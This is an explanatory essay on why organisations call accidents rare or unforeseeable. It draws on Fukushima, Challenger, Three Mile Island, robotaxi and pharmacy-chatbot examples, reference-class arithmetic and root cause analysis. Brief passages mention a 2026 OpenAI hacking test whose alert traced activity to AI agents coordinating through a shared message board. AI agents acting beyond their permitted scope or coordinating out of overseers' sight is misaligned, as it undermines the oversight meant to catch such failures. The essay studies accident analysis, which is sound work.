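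Their argument may be too sweeping. Famous disasters receive unusually thorough investigations, and someone in a large organisation has usually worried about almost any problem. Hindsight bias makes the relevant worry stand out. Investigators need records of repeated decisions to accept a warning to show that an organisation had normalised it. OpenAI's advice in June 2026 that its hacking test need not stop after an alert resembles one such decision, but a single decision over a few weeks is weak evidence of the slow process that Vaughan described.

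### How managers explain large failures

Managers may agree that something has failed but not think they can learn much from it. In *Learning From Failures*, Starbuck and Baumard (2005) examined failures at a telecommunications company and found that managers tended to attribute the large ones to peculiar circumstances and outside causes. Managers who treat every large failure as a special case have no reason to look for anything the failures have in common.

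Investigators can stop at "unprecedented" in good faith, because a large failure is rare and has hundreds of details, and nobody can be sure from one case which details mattered. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, a research review, finds that people learning from a rare event tend to see many idiosyncrasies and much outside interference, and that this suppresses learning in organisations. Uncertainty also encourages wishful thinking and "playing to audiences". The review puts most weight on prior beliefs, because people are unlikely to learn if they think they have nothing to learn.

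Defensiveness makes the problem worse. In *Payoffs and pitfalls of strategic learning* (2008), Starbuck, Barnett and Baumard write that learning from failures "disappears in clouds of rationalization and defensive behavior". Two of them had also carried out the telecommunications study, so this is not independent confirmation. The managers of a single company are also a small basis for conclusions about AI laboratories. Unlike a telephone company, a laboratory can often run a model again from the situation in which it failed, and so turn one rare event into hundreds of observations.

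### Disowning Fukushima

Companies and regulators usually assess a technology's risks before an accident, and a serious accident casts doubt on the assessment. In *Disowning Fukushima*, Downer (2013) asks why this doubt so often fades. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Authorities had assured the public for decades that Japanese reactors were safe, yet confidence in nuclear risk assessment survived in most countries.

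Those assessments calculate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of a reactor's parts. One figure often cited before 2011 was one severe accident per 100,000 reactor-years. The Ecologist's *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (2014) uses actual meltdowns to estimate a rate of about one per 3,000 reactor-years. In a fleet of 400 reactors, the calculated rate would mean one severe accident every 250 years, and the historical rate one every seven and a half. The historical estimate rests on very few accidents and depends on whether Fukushima counts as one meltdown or three, but neither problem comes close to explaining a thirtyfold gap.

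Treating a small probability as zero left the Fukushima plant unprepared for a catastrophe. Workers had to borrow torches from nearby homes to read the gauges. Their radiation meters could not display the high levels a catastrophe would produce, and the emergency plans did not mention cooling the core with seawater.

Downer identifies four arguments used to defend risk assessments after an accident, and calls them the interpretive, relevance, compliance and redemption defences. Each can be partly true. The company that ran the robotaxi in the raincoat example might use any of them to defend its safety tests. The company statements below are invented.

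The interpretive defence is that the assessment did not fail. Engineers design a nuclear plant to withstand a stated set of conditions, its "design basis", and the tsunami exceeded Fukushima's. By one account, the wave reached 49 feet and the backup generators stood 33 feet above sea level. The American Nuclear Society suggested that the plant "could actually be considered a 'success'", given the scale of the disaster. Downer replies that this excuses the builders, who followed the specification they were given, but not the assessors, whose job included choosing a realistic specification. The earthquake was the fourth largest in a century, in an area where scientists expected an earthquake, and experts had repeatedly warned of the danger.

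The robotaxi company might write: "Our vehicle performed as designed. The rainfall that afternoon exceeded the conditions for which we had validated it." This may be true, and it may clear the engineers who wrote the braking software. But people also decided which weather to validate and allowed the car to carry passengers outside that range. An investigator should ask how often such rain falls in the city and what was supposed to take the car off the road when it did.

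The relevance defence is the claim that one assessment failed but was unrepresentative. After Fukushima, commentators blamed an old reactor design or Japan's regulatory culture. Yet an American company had designed the reactors, 23 plants in the United States still used the same type, and US regulators had repeatedly reviewed it and declared it safe. The argument had also failed before. Three years before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, a senior official at the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote that a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was practically impossible in Chernobyl's type of reactor. Afterwards, Western officials called Chernobyl a Soviet accident rather than a nuclear one, and experts routinely left it out of their calculations, which made the remaining reactors look safer.

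The robotaxi company says, "The vehicle was using last year's perception model, which we have since retired." The replacement may well be better. But if the company approved it with the same tests that the old model had passed, the accident still bears on the company's assurances, because it is evidence about those tests.

The compliance defence blames people who broke the rules. Some did break them at Fukushima, where the operator had hidden breaches for years, including by concealing data about cracked pipes. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, concluded that the accident had been preventable and revealed no previously unknown fatal flaw in nuclear power. Downer objects that people in every institution sometimes break rules, so an assessment that assumes perfect obedience is itself wrong. Downer adds that rules cannot cover every situation, and operators in an emergency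 may have to choose between ambiguous instructions.

Human lapses matter most when a company promises extreme reliability. Suppose engineers calculate that a machine will cause a disaster once in 100,000 years if everyone follows the rules, but careless maintenance, which they left out, would cause one every 10,000 years. The combined rate is eleven disasters in 100,000 years, ten of them from careless maintenance. The robotaxi company might explain that "a remote operator did not follow our wet-weather procedure". To judge that explanation, an investigator would need to know how many operators had skipped the procedure on days when nothing happened.

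With the redemption defence, experts admit the error and announce that they have fixed it. The US nuclear regulator found after Fukushima that its assessments did not give enough weight to threats to emergency generators, and it began to revise them. When it licensed two new reactors in Georgia soon afterwards, it did not require them to adopt the changes that might follow from this work, and its own chairman voted against the approval. Downer accepts that assessments improve after accidents, but argues that nobody can know by how much. An accident may come from something that nobody had considered, in which case the calculated risk can be wrong by orders of magnitude. (Whether some accidents are unforeseeable even in principle is a question he takes up in other work.)

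The robotaxi company might announce, "We have added 10,000 images of people in yellow rainwear, and the issue is resolved." This is the most attractive of the four statements because the company admits a fault and does something useful about it, but it fills one gap in the data without explaining how the gap arose. If its test cars never went out in the rain, the data may also lack umbrellas, pushchairs under plastic covers and cyclists in capes. The announcement would be more convincing if the company had looked for such gaps and published what it found.

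The four defences are not fully consistent. A plant cannot have performed as designed and also revealed an error that experts have now corrected. The contradiction is easy to miss because different people usually make the arguments, and a reader who accepts any one of them has a reason to keep trusting the assessment.

Downer's evidence is a selection of reports, official statements and journalism chosen to illustrate each defence. It shows that people made these arguments, but not how often, or how much they affected public confidence. He does not assume that the people making them are dishonest. In a later paper, he recommends tempering accusations of deception by recognising that complex technical knowledge is often ambiguous. An engineer may sincerely believe that a retired model has nothing to do with its replacement.

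### What "nobody could have known" is worth in court

To win a negligence case, an injured person generally has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts judge reasonable care by the risks the company could have foreseen. If a robotaxi company persuades a court that nobody could have foreseen the danger to a child in a yellow raincoat, it may owe nothing for negligence, however badly its car injured the child.

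Under product liability law, a company can in principle be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, but foreseeability still matters in many cases. In many US states, a person who claims that a product's design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. European law lets a manufacturer argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Showing that its own engineers did not know about the defect is not enough, and countries can restrict this defence.

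Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and do not require anyone to have predicted the exact sequence of events. Lawyers on each side therefore have reason to describe the same accident at different levels of detail. The injured child's lawyer would describe a pedestrian in bright clothing whom the software failed to detect, and could produce the earlier reports of that problem. The company's lawyer would prefer as detailed a description as the court will accept.

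American rules of evidence may also encourage a company to fix a fault without explaining it. Federal courts generally do not let a claimant use a later repair as proof of negligence, because that could discourage repairs. Many courts do not extend this protection to the written analysis behind the repair. A company's lawyers may therefore accept that engineers will retrain the software but worry about a memo explaining why it needed retraining.

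A company can argue only once that a given kind of failure was unforeseeable, because the first accident makes the next one foreseeable. It therefore has a financial reason, as well as psychological ones, to present a second accident as different from the first.

The law creates this incentive, but it is much harder to show how far the incentive changes what companies write. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom Downer cites, argued that institutions limit their liability by exploiting ambiguity in the term "operator error", but he was writing about older industries and a different excuse. Researchers can seldom read the legal advice behind a company's statement, so they cannot easily tell whether a lawyer removed a cause from it or the engineers never found one.

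### Incentives to admit a fault

Companies may also gain from accepting blame. CFO, a business magazine, reported on a study by Larissa Tiedens, Fiona Lee and Christopher Peterson of company performance from 1975 to 1995. Companies that attributed poor results to specific, internal causes within their control had better stock performance the following year than those that did not. Investors may have taken the admission as a sign that managers understood the problem and could correct it. Better-run companies may also be more willing to admit mistakes, in which case the admission itself had little effect on the stock. And a company explaining a bad year to shareholders does not face the same legal risk as one explaining how its product injured a child.

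Some evidence also suggests that organisations learn well from spectacular failures. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit and found that they learned more from failures than from successes, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. After the Columbia accident, investigators went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews. Few companies would put that much effort into investigating a chatbot's bad advice. It is also hard to dispute that something went wrong when a rocket is destroyed.

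Measuring such learning is difficult. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests a standard statistical method on simulated data in which no learning occurs, and the method still finds strong evidence of learning. With improved methods, the researchers found no direct evidence that failures had led to learning in liver transplantation. This does not disprove the rocket result, but a company's falling failure rate after an accident is not enough to show that its investigators found the right cause.

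## When does a small probability explain a harm?

An accident's probability can change depending on how someone classifies the accident, and several classifications will usually fit. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of it arise both for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens within a class of events, and for rival accounts, including the one on which a probability is a person's degree of belief. So a company can't avoid the problem by saying that its figure came from expert judgement and not from a count.

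### One accident, three failure rates

Suppose that in one year the robotaxi company's cars drive 50 million miles and pass 20 million pedestrians, and the software fails to recognise 40 of them. The company could describe its record in any of these ways:

| Pedestrians counted | Encounters | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 million | 40 | 1 in 500,000 |
| People out in the rain | 2 million | 30 | 1 in 67,000 |
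| People in yellow raincoats in the rain | 5,000 | 25 | 1 in 200 |

All three rates are correct, and the child in the accident belongs to all three classes. The company could also describe the same 25 failures in the last row as one failure to recognise someone in a yellow raincoat every 2 million miles, which sounds reassuring.

A more narrowly described situation is rarer, but the system may also be much more likely to fail when it arises. For example, a press officer might stress that self-driving cars seldom meet children in yellow raincoats, when those children are the group for whom the software works worst.

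If the description also includes red boots and reflected brake lights, the class may contain only the encounter that failed. The failure rate is then 100 per cent, but a single case is weak evidence. Every accident is unique at this level of detail, so calling one "unprecedented" adds no information. Investigators need a class with enough cases to estimate a failure rate, and its members must be ones that could plausibly fail for the same reason.

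No formula determines which class to use, but a company with a large fleet can compare candidates by how many failures each predicts. If coat colour makes no difference, the company should expect fewer than 0.1 failures among the next 5,000 people in yellow raincoats, based on the general rate for rain, compared with about 25 if colour matters as much as it did last year.

### Small shares and large counts

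Once investigators have chosen a class, they can multiply the failure rate by the exposure. If a chatbot fails once in a million conversations and people hold 100 million conversations with it a day, it fails about 100 times daily. Someone who has 1,000 conversations a year has about a one in 1,000 chance of seeing the failure in that time. A user can reasonably ignore that risk, even though the company should expect the failure to cause harm every day.

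The chance of at least one failure in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of failure in each. If *p* is one in a million, this chance is 63 per cent after a million conversations and more than 99 per cent after five million. The formula assumes the failures are independent, which they may not be. If a news story prompts thousands of people to ask the same awkward question, the company might see no failures for a month and then 3,000 in an afternoon. The average is 100 a day, but the quiet month would have been poor evidence that the product was safe.

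In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the two groups overlap. OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare" and did not say how many people the percentages represented. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, which makes the first group about 1.2 million people a week and the second about 560,000.

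These are counts of people in distress, and OpenAI did not publish how often ChatGPT responded badly to them. It said that undesirable responses about suicide and self-harm had fallen by an estimated 65 per cent, but gave no starting rate. In a separate test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the new model behaved as intended 91 per cent of the time. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 9 per cent failure rate cannot be applied to all 1.2 million people. If the model failed one in 1,000 of them, that would still be 1,200 people every week.

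Rare events are also hard to count, as OpenAI acknowledged by comparing its task to testing for a rare disease. Suppose a detector finds 99 per cent of the people in the first group and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Among a million users, including 1,500 in the first group, it would correctly flag 1,485 people and wrongly flag almost 10,000. A company that counted the flags would overestimate the group more than sevenfold. A detector that missed most cases would lead to an underestimate, so a claim that something is rare depends on how the company looked for it.

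### The heavy tail

The arithmetic so far has concerned a single kind of failure, but a system in the open world faces many kinds, each of which may be too rare to appear in its tests. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual road situation and a car encounters each kind once in 10 million miles. It will encounter one of them every 1,000 miles on average.

Testing does little to solve this problem. In a million miles of testing, the car would meet about 1,000 unusual situations, nearly all of different kinds, and roughly 9,000 kinds would remain unseen. Even if engineers fixed every problem they found, the car would meet an unfamiliar situation about every 1,100 miles.

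Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, compares two imaginary worlds in which a self-driving car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, engineers have seen each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Engineers see only 1 per cent of them in a billion miles of testing, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

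In the second pattern, which statisticians call a heavy tail, very rare events together make up a large part of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that if surprises follow this pattern, a company might never make its cars acceptably safe by driving them and fixing each failure. The cars would also need to detect when they had met something unexpected.

Nobody has established that real roads are like the second world, and Koopman's slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". A company could get some evidence from its own records with a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. If 900 of its last 1,000 surprises were of kinds it had recorded only once, about 90 per cent of the next ones will probably be of kinds it has never seen. If nearly all were repeats, the tail is short and the company has less excuse for leaving any of those problems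 unfixed.

The heavy tail is the best argument for taking "edge case" seriously as an explanation, because it means a competent company could test for years and still miss the situation that caused an accident. But it also makes adding yellow raincoats to the training data a weak remedy, since that covers only one kind of rare situation out of perhaps 10,000. The fix may not work even for that one. Koopman points to a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses.

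An investigator who accepts that unexpected situations will keep occurring should ask what the car was supposed to do in one. Robotaxi companies rely on remote staff to help cars in situations the software can't handle, but the car has to detect that it needs help. Koopman writes that machine-learning software tends to be overconfident in these situations. If the software classified the child as a road sign with high confidence, nothing would have prompted the car to request help, and the same weakness would affect thousands of other rare situations.

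### What one accident does to an estimate

Companies often estimate a failure rate before an accident and keep quoting it afterwards. But the accident is evidence about the rate, and how much it should change the estimate depends on how unlikely the accident would have been if the estimate were right.

The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, that estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 flights, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

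Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 per cent, on the engineers' estimate and about 0.025 per cent on management's. A loss was therefore almost 890 times as likely if the engineers were right.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much that ratio should change someone's belief. A person who was 99 per cent sure that management's figure was right, and gave the engineers' figure the remaining 1 per cent, should be about 90 per cent sure after the accident that the engineers were right. Even someone who had been 99.9 per cent sure of management's figure should now think it has only about an even chance of being right.

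A single accident is much less useful for choosing between two moderate estimates of the failure rate. At a rate of 1 in 50, the chance of a loss in 25 flights is about 40 per cent, which is less than twice the chance at 1 in 100. One accident can therefore discredit a claim of extreme safety without revealing the true rate. NASA lost two of the shuttle's 135 flights, or about one in 68.

There was reason to doubt management's figure before the Challenger accident. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer responsible for protecting the public during launches, had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below one in 100. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried a crew and those rockets had not, so its chance of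 success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They were using a different reference class, but carrying a crew does not by itself make a rocket more reliable.

The officials also misread their near misses. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring a third of the way through its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge that cracks a third of the way through a beam under its ordinary load. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed because it allowed for no cracks at all. If the shuttle really failed only once in 100,000 flights, almost every flight should have been uneventful, so each eroded ring was a reason to raise the estimate. Officials instead cited the erosion in defense of a low one.

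Feynman also showed how to estimate roughly how often problems that nobody has identified will occur. The shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 failures in the first half and three in the second. Engineers had clearly improved the engines, but he still thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or about one in 500 for each engine on each mission.

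AI companies change their products more often than NASA changed its engines, so their past records are harder to use. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that every software update and every change in a car's surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. A robotaxi company that dismisses an accident because it has since replaced the software can't consistently cite the millions of safe miles that the old software drove.

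### Accidents that no one could have predicted

Feynman could estimate how often surprises would come, but a company may object that it couldn't prevent a surprise it couldn't predict. In *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"*, the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2012) separates two reasons an accident may be unpredictable. In a "perfect storm", the uncertainty comes mainly from randomness, because known but rare events happen to coincide. In a "black swan", it comes mainly from ignorance, because people don't know that the event is possible or don't understand how it works. She complains that people have used both images as excuses for not managing a risk until an accident happens. Two sociologists nevertheless argue that some accidents really are unpredictable. One attributes this mainly to coincidence, and the other to mistaken knowledge.

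Charles Perrow set out the argument from coincidence in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that a system is prone to accidents of this kind when it is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that the system's parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that a disturbance spreads quickly and leaves people little time to intervene. A nuclear plant has both properties, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department seldom spreads to another within minutes.

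Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which Downer (2010) retells in *Anatomy of a Disaster*. A blocked filter let moisture leak into a system where it tripped valves and cut the flow of cooling water. Backup valves that should have helped were closed, and a tag on a switch hid the light that would have alerted the operators. A relief valve then stuck, and a faulty indicator misled them about its position. Each fault was minor. Plants run every day with faults like these, and engineers could not remove them all.

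The arithmetic resembles that of the heavy tail, except that the rare events are combinations of faults inside the machine. A system with 1,000 parts has about 166 million different sets of three. If each set had a one in a billion chance each year of failing together in a harmful way, the system would have such an accident about every six years. Nobody could examine 166 million combinations in advance, and the one that finally occurs would look like an astonishing coincidence. (How several safeguards come to fail at once is a subject of its own.)

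Safety engineers have criticised the theory. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) finds that the theory and its main rival use narrow definitions, leave key concepts ambiguous and confuse reliability with safety. Without a clear measure of complexity or coupling, an investigator can call almost any accident in a complicated system "normal".

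Downer argues that mistaken knowledge can cause an accident without a coincidence. He defines an epistemic accident as one that results from a false engineering belief that people had logical and well-founded reasons to hold. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane.

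Investigators found that salt water had seeped between poorly bonded sheets of aluminium, corroded them and helped fatigue cracks to form. The industry already knew that some early 737s cracked, but it relied on two beliefs about their safety that proved wrong on Flight 243. Engineers thought that the cracks would grow slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them. They also thought that if the skin tore, metal straps around each ten-inch panel would redirect the tear, so that a small flap would open and release the pressure harmlessly.

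Downer argues that no engineer can test everything. A test reproduces some of the conditions of use and leaves out others, and engineers have to judge which ones matter. In a later book, *Rational Accidents*, he argues that even the most rigorous assessment can therefore miss errors. By contrast, when a door plug blew out of another Boeing 737 in January 2024, he attributed it in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* to a simple, preventable manufacturing or maintenance error. Both aircraft lost part of the fuselage in flight, but engineers learned something new about how fuselages fail only from the Aloha accident.

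The two theories have different consequences for a company that calls its accident a fluke. Downer writes that a particular normal accident is unlikely to happen again, because that would require the same coincidence, and that it seldom teaches engineers anything fundamental. An epistemic accident is likely to happen again, because the false belief affects every machine built on it. Epistemic accidents are also more likely in highly innovative technology, where people have had less time to discover their mistakes.

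If an AI company believed after careful testing that its software recognised pedestrians in any clothing, it might reasonably claim that it could not have foreseen the raincoat accident. But it would have very little basis for claiming that the accident was rare, because every car in the fleet runs the same software.

### Did somebody know?

The British sociologist Barry Turner thought that warning signs usually precede disasters. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) examined public inquiries into three major disasters. He found that the disasters had in common rigid beliefs within institutions, a problem that distracted attention from the real one, and neglected complaints from outsiders.

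Turner described a disaster as developing in stages. At first, people share beliefs about the hazards they face and take precautions based on those beliefs. *Barry Turner*, an article about his work, describes the "incubation period" that follows as a build-up of unnoticed events that conflict with those beliefs. Eventually one event makes the conflict impossible to ignore. On this account, the final event may be improbable, but the conditions that made it dangerous can have existed for years.

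Kroll and colleagues argue that famous disasters were not freak accidents. One of their strongest cases is Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed its bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, and responded by changing an assumption in the model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money and the bank collapsed. The bank's own staff had identified the mechanism beforehand, so the risk was not visible only in hindsight.

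Many other warnings are vaguer. Downer replies to Turner that at Three Mile Island nothing beforehand distinguished the important faults from a million other imperfections in a working plant. An operator on the morning of the accident would have had to worry about every tag on every switch. An incubation period also has no obvious beginning, so an investigator who goes back far enough will always find something that looks like a warning.

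The choice of cases creates another difficulty. Kroll and colleagues drew on "several salient examples", and Turner began with three disasters that had led to public inquiries. Neither could compare these with organisations that had ignored similar warnings and come to no harm. Suppose 1,000 factories operate for ten years, 900 of them ignore a warning, and ten have a disaster. If the warnings were unrelated to the risk of disaster, about nine of the ten disasters would still happen at factories that had ignored one. A researcher who studied only the disasters might conclude that ignoring warnings caused them.

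Suppose instead that only 300 factories ignored a warning and that nine of the ten disasters happened there. A disaster would then be 21 times as likely in those factories as in the other 700. Researchers would need records from the factories that had no disaster to tell these two situations apart, and such records are seldom available to them. Kroll and colleagues similarly acknowledge that an absence of visible problems does not guarantee that there are none.

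One of their AI examples also fits their argument badly. A company built software to identify American patients who needed extra care, and used each patient's past healthcare costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same conditions, because of unequal access to care, so the software underestimated their needs. Its developers were explicitly concerned about bias and still did not see that their chosen measure was hiding it. They could have found the problem by comparing costs with medical records, so it was foreseeable, but nobody appears to have knowingly kept quiet about it.

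The evidence therefore supports a claim about many disasters, but not all. If Downer is right about Flight 243, the case shows that a disaster can result from a reasonable mistake, but not how often this happens. The case is also open to dispute, since the official investigators called Aloha's maintenance deficient, while the airline said it had complied with all the relevant rules.

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "known". Kroll and colleagues themselves accept Perrow's view that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system. They can still say that people knew of the hazards, because knowing of a hazard is different from knowing the sequence of events that will lead to harm. Engineers at Three Mile Island knew that a reactor could lose its cooling, but nobody predicted the sequence involving the filter, the valves and the tag. At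 Aloha, people knew about the cracks but not how the fuselage would tear. The answer again depends on the choice of reference class, since a company can almost always say that it did not foresee the sequence, but much less often that it did not know of the hazard.

For prevention, knowing the hazard is usually more useful than knowing the specific fault. A plant can install another way to cool the reactor without knowing which fault will make it necessary. The case for unforeseeable accidents therefore holds only when a company knew of a hazard, had good evidence that it was under control, and was wrong. The company would have to produce that evidence and show that any warnings looked no different at the time from the many that came to nothing. OpenAI could hardly show this for the alert on 27 June 2026, because its responders had already traced the activity to agents using a shared message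 board.

### When rarity is the right explanation

Some accidents are the eventual result of a small, well-understood risk. Suppose a robotaxi brakes suddenly on a motorway and the vehicle behind hits it. Engineers find that a cosmic ray altered the car's computer memory in a way its error correction could not repair. Before launch, the company had calculated that this would cause a collision about once in 10 billion miles, and its managers had accepted the risk in writing. The fleet has since driven 8 billion miles, and this is the first such collision.

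At the calculated rate, the chance of at least one collision by now was about 55 per cent, so the accident gives no reason to doubt the calculation. The company can also check the calculation against more common events, such as harmless memory errors. If these appear in the cars' logs about as often as the engineers predicted, thousands of observations support the estimate, as well as the single crash. In this case, "it was rare, and we expected about one" is a good explanation.

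The small probability would not explain the collision if some of the facts were different. If the fleet had driven only 8 million miles, the chance of such a collision would have been 0.08 per cent, and investigators should suspect that the engineers had miscalculated. If most of the memory errors came from one batch of computers, the average would conceal a defect in that batch. If the managers had separately accepted 1,000 risks of this size, the fleet would have a collision from one of them every 10 million miles on average, a total nobody would have approved even though each approval might look reasonable.

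If a slightly more expensive memory chip would have prevented the crash, the company's decision not to buy it is part of the explanation, even if cosmic rays rarely cause crashes. That decision might still be defensible, because the same money might have prevented more injuries if spent elsewhere, such as on training the software in the rain.

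## What do root cause analysis and the Swiss cheese model leave to chance?

Investigators have to look for the causes of an improbable accident to decide whether it was preventable. Many use root cause analysis, a family of methods for working backwards from an accident to something an organisation can fix. Engineers developed it for industry, and hospitals now use it widely, according to *Root Cause Analysis*, a primer from a US health agency. AI companies may have to use it too. The third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI described a need to report the "chain of events" behind an incident and to analyse its root causes, though *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites this as an example of a reporting process that was still underdeveloped.

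The Swiss cheese model depicts how an accident gets past several safeguards, and it influences what many investigators look for. Both root cause analysis and the Swiss cheese model can leave part of an accident unexplained, and people tend to attribute that part to chance.

### From timeline to corrective action

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy chain's chatbot whether she can take a cold remedy with her blood pressure tablets, and the chatbot says yes. The remedy contains a decongestant that can raise blood pressure, and two days later she is in hospital.

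Investigators start with a timeline. From the chatbot's logs, they can recover the customer's question, the documents the search tool found, the answer the model drafted and the result from a filter that checks answers for dangerous advice. A good timeline also includes earlier events, such as a change the company made to the chatbot's instructions. It gives the order of events but does not show which mattered.

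To find that out, many teams use the "five whys". They ask why the event happened, then why that happened, and so on about five times. Taiichi Ohno made the technique central to Toyota's production system, and the World Health Organization and the English National Health Service promote it for hospitals. Two teams investigating the pharmacy's chatbot might produce these answers:

| Question | First team | Second team |
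|---|---|---|
| Why did the customer get unsafe advice? | The chatbot had not seen the leaflet's warning about blood pressure | The chatbot answered a question that a pharmacist should have handled |
| Why? | Its search tool could not read the leaflet | No pharmacist was on duty, and the chatbot answers everything at night |
| Why? | The leaflet was a scanned image | Managers had switched off a reply asking customers to wait until morning |
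| Why? | The manufacturer sends scans and nobody converts them | They judged the chatbot by how many questions it settled without staff |
| Why? | The supply contract does not specify a format | The company had bought it to cut staffing costs |

Every answer in both columns is true, but the first team's root cause is a contract and the second team's is a cost-cutting plan. If the company only rewrites the contract, the chatbot will still give medical advice at night with nobody to consult. If it only brings back the night pharmacist, the search tool will still miss scanned leaflets during the day.

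Real investigations have the same problem. *The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) analyses a case in which a hospital patient received someone else's medicine. One chain of whys runs from a missing wristband to a jammed label printer and ends at the printer's poor design. Another runs from two patients with similar names in one room, through a nurse shortage and a norovirus outbreak, to a culture of "just get the job done". A fuller diagram of the incident has more than 75 causes and contributing factors on 30 pathways, and an investigator who followed a single chain would name one of them as the root.

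Card also questions the assumption that the last cause in the chain is the best one to fix. If nurses could not give a drug without first checking the wristband, the same mistake would be impossible, whatever was wrong with the printer.

A fault tree can show more than one chain of causes. Engineers put the harm at the top and branch downwards, marking whether each event requires all the causes below it or any one of them. In the pharmacy case, the customer gets unsafe advice only if the model drafts an unsafe answer and the filter misses it. The model drafts an unsafe answer if the search tool fails to supply the warning or if the model misreads it. Suppose each of those two faults affects 0.5 per cent of such questions, and the filter misses 1 per cent of unsafe drafts. About 1 per cent of the questions then produce an unsafe draft, and about one in 10,000 leads to unsafe advice.

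That figure covers only the faults that someone thought to put in the tree, and multiplying their probabilities makes sense only if the faults are unrelated. System safety notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that traditional methods assume failures are random so that engineers can calculate the probability of a loss. Kroll and colleagues write that organisations often accept a manufacturer's low failure rate for each part, which assumes proper maintenance, then multiply these rates and ignore the small result.

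In the last step, corrective action, the investigators recommend a change and ideally check later that it worked. Trainers often illustrate the process with a story about a monument in Washington, where cleaning was damaging the stone. In the story, the monument needed cleaning because of bird droppings, the birds came to eat spiders, the spiders came to eat midges, and the midges came because of the lights. Card reports that much of the story is wrong, but that a consultant did recommend turning on the lights an hour later than usual. Midge numbers fell by about 85 per cent, but tourists who had driven hundreds of miles to take photographs complained every day, and the change was reversed.

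### When every part works

Now suppose that nothing in the pharmacy's system is broken. The search tool finds the leaflet, which has a warning for people with high blood pressure. The company has told the model to mention only the warnings that apply to the customer, because people were not reading long lists. A customer mentions her tablets early in a long conversation, and twenty messages later asks whether the remedy is suitable for her. By then another program has shortened the conversation to save computing costs, and dropped details of medicines bought elsewhere to protect customers' privacy. The model therefore leaves out the warning, and the filter, which compares answers with the leaflet, finds no false statement.

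Asking why the warning was missing leads to the shortened conversation and then to the privacy rule, which worked as intended. An investigator looking for a broken part finds only an unlucky combination of a long conversation and a medicine from another shop, and may write the incident up as an edge case.

The combination need not be rare. If the program shortens one conversation in 20, and two customers in five take a medicine from elsewhere, then 2 per cent of conversations involve both, assuming the two are unrelated. The event looks exceptional only because the investigator started with a list of parts, none of which had failed. Kroll and colleagues stress that many accidents happen when everything in a system works as intended. Nancy Leveson designed STAMP, the main alternative to these methods, to explain such accidents.

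With machine learning, a chain of whys can also end at an error rate. Engineers often specify a model's performance as an average, such as correct answers to 99.9 per cent of test questions. A model that meets this target is within its specification even when it gives an answer that puts someone in hospital. If the team then asks why the answer was wrong, an engineer can reply that the model is wrong one time in 1,000, which does not explain what caused this error. The team would learn more by collecting the wrong answers and looking for what they have in common.

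### What hospitals' analyses recommend

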